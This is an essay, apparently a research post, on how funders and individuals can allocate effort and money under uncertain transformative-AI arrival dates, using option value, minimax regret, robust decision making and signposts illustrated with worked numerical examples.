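Several people responded to METR's report by calling for an immediate change of plans. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028 unless somebody slows it down, and that most people doing non-technical work on AI safety are following plans that won't produce results within six to twelve months. Jurkovic wants them to press AI companies to pause or slow down voluntarily, or lobby California's government to make them, and thinks lobbying in Washington would become worthwhile after an incident about ten times as severe as the AI attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also thinks humans could plausibly lose control of AI within six to twelve months,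 though he stresses how uncertain this is.

For the researcher in the first example, a rise in the probability of early AI from 30% to 60% would be enough to favor the early scenario. Its weight would double to 1.8, while the late scenario's would fall to 0.4, or to 0.56 if the future is worth 40% more there. Even if having less time halved her leverage in the early scenario, its weight would be 0.9, still higher than the late scenario's.

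The student's decision is far more sensitive. With no allowance for leverage, her degree is the better choice when 15% of decision importance lies before 2029, but the worse choice once that share passes about 17.5%, assuming the later periods shrink in proportion. Greenblatt's 15% fits the forecasts he made before METR's report, and almost any reasonable response to the report would push the share above 17.5%. *Enough about AI timelines*, by a leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that an intervention is probably "too finicky" if its value depends on every small change in the forecasts. That is a good rule for someone campaigning for a pause, which would help on most timelines, but a student with a close decision can't ignore small changes.

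But a shorter timeline also reduces what most people can do. A sixteen-year-old who hopes to work in AI policy has almost no influence over what happens in 2027. Suppose she would have a tenth as much influence if transformative AI arrives early as she would if it arrives late. Even at a 60% chance of early arrival, the early scenario gets a weight of 0.06 (0.6 × 0.1) against 0.4 for the late one, so she should stay in school. The same applies, less strongly, to a professor with no contacts in government or at an AI company, who may do more good by continuing to train students than by becoming an inexperienced lobbyist.

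A successful campaign for a pause would also make AI arrive late. The pause would be worth much more if researchers were ready to use the time, and governments had staff who could inspect data centres and negotiate an agreement. Some people therefore need to keep working on slow projects even if everyone in the field believes the November forecasts. Mowshowitz, who thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%, says a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it relies on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. Few individuals can avoid both problems, but a field of several thousand people can if they don't all change jobs at once.

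## Which long-horizon investments can wait

A funder who sets money aside for the late arrival of transformative AI doesn't have to spend it all now. Some projects are deferrable, meaning they lose little value if she starts them later, while others are time-critical and would lose most of their value. A long payoff horizon doesn't determine which kind a project is. A rail line and a programme against lead poisoning can both take decades to deliver most of their benefits. A city that builds the line ten years late will still have passengers for it, but a lead programme delayed from 2027 to 2037 will be too late to protect the toddlers of 2027 at the age when lead harms them most.

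### What waiting loses and gains

Some investments are time-critical because the opportunity to make them ends. Age limits the time for early schooling and parenthood, and events can end other opportunities. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a deal in which the United States and China each promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, whoever builds it first. Both have reason to sign while neither knows who will win, because a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to them than a 20% chance of all of it. Once one country has won, it has no reason to share, so waiting for more information would destroy the opportunity.

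In other cases, the damage from waiting accumulates. Carbon dioxide stays in the air, and a machine installed in 2032 to stun shrimp before slaughter does nothing for those that suffocated in 2027. A short delay does little harm, but each further year adds to the loss.

A project can also be time-critical because it takes a long time to build. Forethought thinks even superintelligence might not dramatically speed up the negotiation of new treaties and institutions. If governments will need a scientific field by 2050 and it takes twenty years to mature, someone has to start it by 2030. But transformative AI has more time to overtake a project that takes that long, so slow-building projects are often the hardest to judge. Funders who start now may waste their money if AI arrives early, but they may miss the deadline if they wait and AI turns out to be late.

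Early work can compound. If a research field grows by 15% a year because its members train newcomers, one person who joins in 2027 adds as much to its size in 2040 as two who join in 2032.

Waiting can also bring better information and cheaper methods, which should be weighed against these losses. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has fallen about 13-fold a year. The costs of land and concrete have not fallen like this, so cheaper AI is a much better reason to postpone a calculation than to postpone building a tunnel.

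| Investment | What waiting loses | What waiting could gain | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing lead exposure | Protection for each year's toddlers | Little | No |
| Teaching children to read | The years on which later lessons build | Little | No |
| Having a child | Fertility | A clearer view of the child's future | Not for long |
| Stunning shrimps | A year of less painful deaths | Better-tested machines | No |
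| Cleaner power plants and buildings | Decades of locked-in emissions | Cheaper technology | Not once construction is due |
| Raising the pension age | Years of notice for workers | Knowledge of future growth | No |
| Wild animal welfare research | Experts and years of field-building | Cheaper modelling | Only if a core team remains |
| A university degree | Some years of higher pay | Knowledge of whether paid work will last | Often |
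| Rail in a spread-out county | Years of service, perhaps higher building costs | Knowledge of what driverless cars do to ridership | Often, if the city keeps the land |
| Tax rises for pensions | A somewhat larger rise later | Knowledge of future growth | For some years |
| Buying carbon removal | Little, if others develop the method | Much lower prices | Yes |

Climate and pension policies appear on both sides of the table, so a funder should sort projects by what would be lost by delaying them, rather than label a whole cause urgent or not.

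### Where option value comes from

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Claude Henry studied it using the example of a planned motorway around Paris that threatened public forests. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), he proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed the idea for natural land.

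Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the basic model. An official can develop a piece of land now or preserve it for one more period. Development is permanent. If she preserves the land, she learns which use is worth more before she chooses again. Then

Option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve]),

where E is the average over what might happen and the values are those of the second period. The left-hand term is what she gets if she learns first and then chooses. The right-hand term is what she gets if she picks whichever use looks better on average. The difference is never negative, because an official who learns something can always ignore it.

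Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck analysed the same choice for companies in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Suppose a factory costs $1,600 and makes one item a year forever. The item sells for $200 today, and from next year it will sell for either $300 or $100, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building today brings in $2,200 on average, for a profit of $600. A company that waits a year loses the first $200 but builds only if the price rises, so its expected profit is $773 in today's money.

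A project can be worth more than it costs and still be worth postponing. In simulations, *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) found that waiting could be best until the benefits were twice the cost. Fisher proved that the land model and the factory model are equivalent, and that the option to wait has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. Ben Bernanke's rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) was to invest only when delay costs more than the information is worth.

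That rule doesn't always favour waiting, because inaction can be irreversible too. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) explains that a power company can't recover what it spends on pollution filters, which is a reason to wait, but that pollution can permanently damage an ecosystem, which is a reason to act. It also describes a model by the economist Charles Kolstad in which pollution is permanent. In that model, a society that expects to learn faster should pollute less now if cutting emissions involves no sunk cost. If part of the cost is sunk, expecting to learn faster can justify either more or less pollution now.

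The same distinction applies to the cases in the table. A city can't recover money it has spent on a railway, and a lead programme that starts late can't help children who have already grown up. Option value therefore counts against building the railway at once, because the city can still build it later, and in favour of starting the lead programme, because the funder can still stop it.

### How much delay is too much

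Suppose a project costs 100 and is worth 250 unless transformative AI arrives within five years, which has a probability of 0.4 and would make the project worthless. Acting now yields 0.6 × 250 − 100 = 50 in expectation. A funder who waits five years spends the 100 only if AI has not arrived. If the delay costs her a share d of the project's value, waiting yields

0.6 × (250 × (1 − d) − 100) = 90 − 150d.

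Waiting is better if d is below about 0.27. If delay loses nothing, the option to wait is worth 40, because it gives a 40% chance of saving the 100.

The amount of money at risk matters as much as the probability. Changing only the cost gives very different limits.

| Cost of the project | Waiting wins if delay loses less than |
|---|---|
| 100, all of it lost if AI comes early | 27% |
| 100, of which the funder gets 80 back if AI comes early | 5% |
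| 20 | 5% |
| 100 now, but 50 in five years | 47% |
| 100 now, but 10 in five years | 63% |

Cheap projects should therefore start early unless delay is nearly harmless, which strengthens the case for work on lead. A funder can also reduce the risk of starting an expensive project by paying in yearly instalments and keeping the right to stop.

### When waiting does not settle the question

The example assumes that the funder will know after five years whether AI has made the project worthless. Nashville waited a long time but learned little about how many passengers driverless cars would take. Pindyck doubted that time would resolve the uncertainty about global warming, acid rain or the extinction of species, because estimates of the damage keep changing.

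Suppose the funder has a chance q of learning the answer by the end of the wait, and otherwise knows no more than she does today. Waiting then yields 50 + 40q − 150d, so it is better than acting now only if d is below 0.27q. She should therefore wait only if delay loses less than about 13% of the project's value when q is 50%, or less than about 3% when q is 10%.

In the example, the project is also safe once five years have passed. Suppose instead that it takes ten years to pay off and is worthless if AI arrives first. With equal weights on the fast and slow forecasters, a project that starts now has a 48% chance of paying off in time, so it yields 20 on average. If the funder waits five years, there is a 56% chance that she will go ahead and a 41% chance that the project will pay off. Waiting yields about 46 if delay loses nothing else, and it beats acting now if d is below roughly a quarter.

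On the slow forecast, acting now yields about 112 and waiting yields at most 98. Waiting lowers expected costs by only 8, because AI will probably not arrive within five years. But it also moves the payoff from 2036 to 2041, which gives AI five more years to arrive first and lowers expected benefits by about 22. Someone who is fairly confident that AI will be late should therefore start this project now, even if delay does no other harm.

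### Research that needs calendar time

Research that consists mostly of reasoning is the clearest candidate for waiting. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check each step, and that a group of independent mathematicians announced the next day that it had passed several checkers. If a foundation had endowed a thirty-year institute for the problem in 2020, it would now need another use for most of the money.

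Routine calculations have become cheap too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on fifty unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent solved forty-nine, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. A researcher who costs $100,000 a year and finishes one such problem every working day would cost about $450 per problem.

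The saving is smaller for research as a whole. Chandra and colleagues chose problems that involve applying known techniques, and they find current agents poor at judging which problems are interesting and at switching to a simpler one when they get stuck. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article also expected the cost of checking AI's work to fall much more slowly than the cost of producing it. If a funder postpones all routine physics, students lose the problems they learn from, so she may save money on calculations but end up with fewer people who can judge the answers.

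A study that has to follow living people can't speed up in the same way. Researchers in Dunedin, New Zealand, have followed 1,037 people born there in 1972 and 1973. They measured blood lead in more than 500 of them at age 11 and tested their IQ at 38. In 2017 they reported that participants with 5 micrograms more lead per decilitre of blood as children scored about 1.6 IQ points lower at 38, after adjusting for childhood IQ, the mother's IQ and family background. The study can't prove that lead caused the difference, but leaded petrol exposed rich and poor children in Dunedin alike, so poverty is a less likely explanation than in most cities.

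If researchers enrolled newborns in a study in 2027, they could not test them at age 38 until 2065. A superintelligent AI in 2040 could design a better study, but it would still have to wait 38 years to test newborns at that age. It might instead find answers in old data, or measure childhood lead in baby teeth that families had kept, but it could not recover a blood pressure reading or a school test that nobody took.

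| Research | What sets the pace | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs and theoretical calculations | Reasoning | Yes, unless someone needs the result soon |
| Searching for drug candidates | Reasoning and laboratory tests | Mostly |
| Analysing stored data or samples | Reasoning, if the material lasts | Mostly |
| Field trials of crops | Growing seasons | Only by getting the results later |
| Cohort studies like Dunedin's | Human lives | No, because each generation grows up once |
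| Records of wildlife and climate | The years themselves | No |

Forethought argues that searching manually for drug candidates today helps only until AI makes such searches much faster. By contrast, the insects of 2027 can't be counted in 2032. Field trials fall in between, because a crop trial that starts in 2032 can answer the same question as one that starts in 2027, but five years later.

A long study isn't worth funding just because it needs calendar time. With equal weights on the two forecasters, there is only about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by 2065, so a new cohort study has to justify its cost mostly through results from childhood. Existing studies are a better investment. The Dunedin participants will turn 60 in 2032 and 2033, and there is about a 55% chance that this happens before transformative AI arrives. Researchers can compare the new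 measurements with five decades of earlier ones.

Even within one study, some of the work can wait. Researchers could take blood samples in 2027, freeze them, and leave most of the analysis until it is cheaper. The data would probably still be useful after transformative AI arrives, since Forethought argues that collecting good data now could help people train useful AI systems sooner.

### Partial commitments

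Pindyck notes that governments can also begin with limited policies instead of choosing between full action and delay. A city can buy the land for a rail line before anyone builds houses on it. It can finish the design and get permits, which often take years and cost far less than construction. A health funder can run a pilot in one district, and a small research field can keep a core team employed.

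To see what such a step is worth, take the project that costs 100 and suppose that a five-year delay would lose 40% of its value. Acting now yields 50 and waiting yields 30. Now suppose that 15 of the 100 pays for land, design and permits, and that doing this part at once reduces the loss from delay to 10%. The funder pays the other 85 in five years, and only if AI has not arrived. The staged plan yields

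−15 + 0.6 × (225 − 85) = 69,

which is better than either alternative. If AI comes early, she loses 15 instead of 100, and less than that if she can sell the land.

The staged plan beats acting now only if the funder has at least a 44% chance of learning within five years whether AI will make the project worthless. If she gets no new information in that time, the plan yields only 35, because the project starts late and she is no better able to decide whether to finish it.

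Pilots produce information that waiting alone would not, as Coefficient Giving found with its small early grants on lead. But a pilot mostly shows whether a programme works today. A trial of school tutoring in 2027 could show that pupils read better, but it would not show how valuable reading will be to them in 2045.

Partial commitments also expire. Permits lapse, engineers with nothing to build find other jobs, and developers try to acquire reserved land. A core team therefore needs real work, such as maintaining a data series or training a few students each year.

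A funder can also keep paying for options that she never uses. To prevent this, she could decide in advance what would make her go ahead with the investment. A city that buys a rail corridor in 2027 might commit in advance to building the line in 2032 unless, by then, shared driverless vehicles carry a third of the corridor's commuters for about the price of a bus ride. City officials can count those passengers without agreeing on when transformative AI will arrive.

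## Dividing a budget with minimax regret

A funder dividing a whole budget between quick and slow projects would also like to do so without first settling when transformative AI will arrive. This is hard to settle because forecasters disagree about both the date and what AI still needs. Some think larger versions of today's systems will be enough, while others think AI needs new ideas. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

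Researchers call this deep uncertainty, which means that experts don't agree on a model of how the future will unfold or on the probabilities to put into it. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) recommends using several models, learning as events unfold, and looking for solutions that hold up across many possible futures. One way to choose without probabilities is to compare regrets.

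### A two-by-two example

Suppose a funder can choose between short bets, which pay off within a few years, and long bets, which take about fifteen. AI is early if it arrives before the long bets pay off. Short bets do less good if AI is late, because some of them prepare for AI that has not yet arrived. The table shows how much good her whole budget would do, in arbitrary units.

| | AI arrives early | AI arrives late |
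|---|---|---|
| Everything on short bets | 10 | 3 |
| Everything on long bets | 2 | 15 |

In 1951 the American statistician Leonard Savage proposed judging a choice by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available choice in the same scenario. Putting everything on short bets has a regret of 0 if AI is early and 12 if it is late, while putting everything on long bets has a regret of 8 if AI is early and 0 if it is late. Minimax regret picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest, so a funder who can't divide her money should choose the long bets.

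She can do better by dividing it. If a share x goes to long bets, and every dollar does as much good as the last, the budget yields 10 − 8x if AI is early and 3 + 12x if it is late. The regrets are 8x and 12(1 − x). Raising x increases the first and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

8x = 12(1 − x), so x = 12 / (8 + 12) = 0.6.

She should put 60% into long bets, and her regret will be 4.8 whichever scenario occurs.

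She gets the same number if she asks what probability of early arrival, p, would give long and short bets equal expected value. Switching from long bets to short ones gains 8 if AI is early and loses 12 if it is late, so she is indifferent when 8p = 12(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6. This is the previous equation with p in place of x. The share that goes to long bets therefore equals the probability of early arrival above which short bets are better. If short bets were better only when early arrival was more than 90% likely, long bets would get 90% of the money.

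### Why the rule splits a budget

The economist Charles Manski has studied the same problem in medicine. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes a planner who must choose between treatments A and B and knows only the lowest and highest average outcome each could have. If L stands for the lowest and U for the highest, minimax regret gives treatment B to this share of patients:

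(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)].

Short bets yield 3 to 10, and long bets yield 2 to 15. The long share is therefore (15 − 3) / [(15 − 3) + (10 − 2)], which is 0.6 again.

Manski explains the split as a balance between two errors. If everyone gets A, nobody can wrongly get B, but every patient suffers if A turns out to be worse. If the planner divides the patients, some will get the worse treatment either way, but the total harm is limited. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) cites Manski's proof that minimax regret never gives everything to one option as long as either could turn out better, and gives a formula for the largest regret. For the funder, this is 8 × 12 / (8 + 12) = 4.8, compared with 8 without splitting.

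An older rule, maximin, ranks choices only by their worst outcomes. If the funder knew nothing beyond the ranges above and followed maximin, she would put everything on short bets, because their worst result is 3 rather than 2. She would give up 12 units if AI came late in order to guarantee that one extra unit. According to lecture slides from cemmap, a London research centre for econometrics, Savage called maximin "ultra-pessimistic" and emphasised that minimax regret is not.

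Some choices cannot be split. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) gives the example of laws or norms that require a planner to treat all patients alike. The planner should then choose the treatment that more than half of the patients would have received if splitting were allowed. Nashville's voters also had to accept or reject a single plan. In the earlier hypothetical estimate, the maximum regret was $2.7 billion for building the rail lines and $1.2 billion for waiting, so minimax regret would have favoured waiting.

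Manski and two colleagues have also applied minimax regret to climate policy. Several dozen groups run climate models, and nobody has found a reliable way to rank the models. Researchers usually combine the results into a single projection. Manski and his colleagues instead treated each model as possibly correct and used the rule to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. A funder can treat rival AI forecasts the same way instead of averaging them.

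### What expected value would do

As with the schools and the medicine, a funder who maximises expected value with constant returns puts her whole budget into one kind of bet. In the example, long bets have the higher expected value whenever the probability of early arrival is below 60%. Weighting the fast and slow forecasters equally gives about a 59% chance that transformative AI arrives within fifteen years, so she funds only long bets. If she raises the weight on the fast forecaster from 50% to 52%, she funds only short ones. Nobody can justify a weight that precise, but a mistake this close to the threshold loses little. At a 61% chance of early arrival, choosing long bets loses only 0.2 units on average.

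Diminishing returns remove the jump. Suppose the good done by each kind of bet grows with the logarithm of the money it receives, so that every doubling adds the same amount. To keep the algebra simple, suppose also that short bets matter only if AI is early, with a stake of 10, and long bets only if it is late, with a stake of 15. The funder then maximises

p × 10 × log(1 − x) + (1 − p) × 15 × log(x).

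At the best split, the last dollar spent on either kind of bet does the same amount of good, so 10p / (1 − x) = 15(1 − p) / x. Each kind of bet therefore gets money in proportion to its stake multiplied by the probability that it matters. If p is 0.6, this product is 0.6 × 10 = 6 for short bets and 0.4 × 15 = 6 for long bets, so each gets half the budget.

| Weight on the fast forecaster | Chance of AI within fifteen years | Long share, constant returns | Long share, logarithmic returns | Long share, minimax regret |
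|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0% | 7% | 60% |
| 75% | 77% | 0% | 31% | 60% |
| 50% | 59% | 100% | 51% | 60% |
| 25% | 42% | 100% | 68% | 60% |
| 0% | 24% | 100% | 83% | 60% |

The last column never changes because minimax regret, with constant returns, ignores the probabilities altogether.

Logarithmic returns diminish faster than the square-root returns in the earlier examples, and they make the first dollar so valuable that every possible scenario gets some money. They suit a foundation large enough to fund all the best projects in a field. A donor who gives $1,000 hardly changes what the next dollar can do, so constant returns describe her case better.

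A funder should still consider what others are spending, because returns diminish as total spending grows. Suppose the ideal split is even, and other donors have already put $80 million into short bets and $20 million into long ones. A funder with $40 million should then put all of it into long bets. Her portfolio would look like an extreme bet on late AI, but it would make the combined portfolio more balanced.

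### Using a range of forecasts

Minimax regret uses no probabilities, and expected value needs a single one. A funder who trusts neither approach can take a range of probabilities from rival forecasts and minimise the largest expected regret within it. If a share x goes to long bets, her expected regret is

8x × p + 12(1 − x) × (1 − p).

The fast forecaster puts the chance of early arrival at 95% and the slow one at 24%. With 60% of the money in long bets, the expected regret is 4.8 at every probability from 24% to 95%. Any other split raises expected regret for one of the forecasters, so the best share for long bets is still 60%. If both forecasters gave less than a 60% chance of early arrival, everything should go to long bets, and if both gave more, everything should go to short ones. The forecasts therefore affect the split only when they agree on which bet is better.

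In a variant that responds more gradually, the funder compares the split with what she would do if she fully believed each forecaster, rather than with what she would do if she knew the future. On the fast forecast, short bets have an expected value of 9.65 and long bets 2.65, so putting a share x of the budget in long bets loses 7x. On the slow forecast, long bets are 7.2 units better, so the same split loses 7.2(1 − x). The two losses are equal when the long share is about 51%.

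Suppose METR's report on faster AI research persuades her that the fast forecaster deserves a weight between 40% and 90%. The chance of early arrival then lies between 52% and 88%. The first method still gives 60% to long bets, because the range includes 60%. The variant gives them 21%, because short bets are better by 5.6 units at one end of the range and long bets by only 1.5 at the other. The variant is better for most funders, since they can shift money in response to new evidence without settling on one forecast.

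### Objections to minimax regret

Adding an option that nobody would choose can change the answer minimax regret gives. Suppose a consultant offers the funder an emergency plan to borrow heavily and spend everything within three years. The plan would yield 16 units of value if AI came early but do 200 units of harm if AI came late. Even on the fast forecast, its expected value is only 5.2, compared with 9.65 for short bets.

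| Choice | Early | Late | Largest regret without the emergency plan | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short bets | 10 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Long bets | 2 | 15 | 8 | 14 |
| Emergency plan | 16 | −200 | – | 215 |

The best result with early AI is now 16 instead of 10, so long bets look much worse by comparison. A funder who can't split her money switches from long bets to short ones. If she can split it, the long share falls from 60% to 30%, even though the emergency plan gets nothing. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this kind of objection in 1954. In the same year, Savage published axioms that imply people should maximise expected value using their own probabilities.

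A defender of minimax regret could reply that the new option shows how much good is possible if AI comes early. This is reasonable when the option is realistic, but not when taking it would be reckless. Decision theorists agree on discarding an option if another does at least as well in every scenario, but this doesn't remove the emergency plan, which is the best choice if AI is early. The funder could exclude any option that loses on every forecast she takes seriously, but she would then be using probabilities, though only roughly.

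The split also depends on how someone defines the scenarios. Suppose the late scenario covers two equally likely cases. Long bets yield 9 if AI comes moderately late and 21 if it comes very late, which averages to the original 15, and short bets yield 3 in both. Listing the cases separately raises the largest late regret from 12 to 18, and the long share rises from 60% to 69%. Someone who prefers short bets could instead divide the early scenario into two equally likely cases. If short bets yield 14 and long bets 0 in one case, and 6 and 4 in the other, the averages are unchanged but the long share falls to 46%.

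Manski answers that evidence and plausible theory should determine the list of scenarios. He also admits that the theory can't account for possibilities nobody has thought of. The evidence about AI is compatible with many lists, so a funder should calculate the split with several. If the long share stays between 46% and 69% across them, she can at least reject a plan that puts 95% of the budget on either side.

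The payoffs can also be biased. Sarma and colleagues point out that people can easily picture the harm from being unprepared for early AI, and will know whom to blame. The harm from preparing too much is harder to see, because nobody can count the innovations that a premature rule prevented. A committee that fills in the table from memory may therefore underestimate the regret of short bets if AI is late. If that regret is really 18 instead of 12, minimax regret puts 69% of the money into long bets.

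The most serious objection to minimax regret is that ignoring good probabilities is wasteful. If the chance of early arrival is 95%, the 60% split yields 5.45 units on average, 44% less than putting everything on short bets. The rule would give the same split even if the chance of late arrival were one in a thousand.

Manski recommends minimax regret for people who can't find a credible probability distribution, and there is some reason to think AI forecasters are in that position. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment, and the direction in which forecasts have moved, as fairly robust signals, but predictions of specific dates as weak ones. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on AGI, because AGI has not yet arrived. Forecasts can also affect when it arrives, since an early predicted date attracts money and talent that speed up the work.

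*Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) gives another defence of minimax regret. A choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best one in every scenario, so its user doesn't need to know which scenario is true. But the maximum regret here is 4.8, which is not small. The funder avoids the worst mistakes, but she gets only 5.2 of a possible 10 units if AI is early and 10.2 of a possible 15 if it is late. Where forecasts carry some information, expected value with diminishing returns is a better starting point, and the regret table is useful for checking whether the result would be disastrous if the forecasts were wrong.

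### Testing a plan in thousands of futures

Two scenarios are also too few to show how a real plan might fail. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method called robust decision making, which uses computers to examine many more. Planners first agree on their goals, options and what they don't know. Analysts then simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, without saying how likely each is, and search the results for the few conditions that the failures share. The planners revise the plan and test it again. They often add signposts, which are measurements they can use to detect those conditions in time to change course.

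In one early application, RAND worked with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California. The agency planned to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water more than sixfold by 2025, but it had not considered climate change. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how the researchers combined 21 climate models with assumptions about building, costs and the ground's ability to absorb rain, then tested the plan in 200 scenarios with declining rainfall. The plan failed in nearly 120 of them, with failure defined as water and shortages together costing more than $3.75 billion over 35 years, about 20% above the expected cost.

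The plan tended to fail when three things happened together: rainfall fell sharply, climate change greatly reduced imported water, and less rain soaked into the groundwater basin. The researchers then added a signpost. If the five-year average gap between available water and demand fell below a set level, the agency would save more water and capture more storm water. With this change, the plan failed in only about 30 scenarios.

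Doing everything immediately would have eliminated almost all the failures, and many of the measures were cheaper than importing water. But it would have taken staff time and political goodwill, which the model didn't include. The researchers therefore left the agency to decide how much risk to remove. The test left out every future in which rainfall stayed the same or increased, so the 120 failures don't mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

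RAND later tested the plan of a much larger supplier, which serves about 19 million people. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* combined 101 climates with four patterns of growth and several other uncertainties to make 4,848 futures. In the half where a major water project went ahead, the plan failed in 565 of 2,424. With moderate growth, shortages usually followed if local temperatures rose by about 2.5°F and local rainfall fell even slightly, unless the distant regions that supply the district became much wetter. Those figures became candidate signposts. Political and scientific concerns have since led to the withdrawal of the project's permit application, so the other half of the futures, where the plan failed more often, may have been more useful to study.

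A funder could run a small version of this test in a spreadsheet. Ten arrival dates, four reasons for delay and five assumptions about how much of each project's benefit survives AI would give 200 futures. She might find that her portfolio fails mainly when AI is late because of an investment bust. That would be a reason to sell some AI shares, even if she can't say how likely a bust is.

### Signposts for the arrival of AI

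Work on AI arrival dates has usually borrowed these ideas as principles rather than calculations. *Broad Timelines* argues for a portfolio across arrival dates, and Forethought weights each scenario by its probability and leverage, which is an expected-value method. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep its long-term options open. Sarma and colleagues come closest to robust decision making. They separate policies that are useful on any timeline from those that depend on a date, and list indicators to watch.

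Participants at a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) discussed "no-regrets" actions for the government and warning signs of more general and autonomous AI. Such actions may still have regret in Savage's sense. In the earlier example, a project that yields 6 units no matter when AI arrives falls 4 short of the best choice if AI is early and 9 short if it is late, so its maximum regret is larger than that of the 60% split.

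Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise their assumptions about long timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against treating these thresholds as automatic triggers. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were expected to stay hard for years, and governments didn't change policy dramatically after any one of these events.

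Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. The April 2026 RAND report listed FrontierMath as a test on which AI remained well below expert level. By September, AI was scoring 94% on it. A health funder who had tied her budget to that test would have had to cut her long projects within months, although nothing had changed in the clinics she supports. She needs signposts tied more closely to the reasons her projects might lose value. In the table, the first threshold comes from Sarma and colleagues, and the others are illustrative.

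| What to watch | Signpost | What the funder does |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | AI substantially automates more than half of it | Reviews new projects that need over ten years |
| The economy | Labour productivity grows by over 4% a year for two years | Reviews projects that work mainly by raising wages |
| Investment | Spending on AI training falls for two years | Considers more long bets |
| Diplomacy | The United States and China cap AI training | Adds long bets if the cap rules out transformative AI |
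| The calendar | Transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2031 | Lowers the weight on the fast forecaster |

Signposts work well in water planning because a basin empties over years, but AI could give much less warning. Sarma and colleagues think annual reviews will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. They also point out that a government can wait for job losses before paying out more unemployment insurance, but it has to build the payment system in advance.

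False alarms also do harm, because staff leave when a funder stops a project and may not return when she restarts it. She could therefore let a signpost affect new grants first and cap how much of the budget each one moves, say at ten percentage points. In the two-by-two example, moving that much from long bets to short ones gains 0.8 units if AI is early and loses 1.2 if it is late. The move is worthwhile only if she believes, after seeing the signpost, that early arrival is more than 60% likely, so she still needs a rough probability when she decides what should count as a warning.
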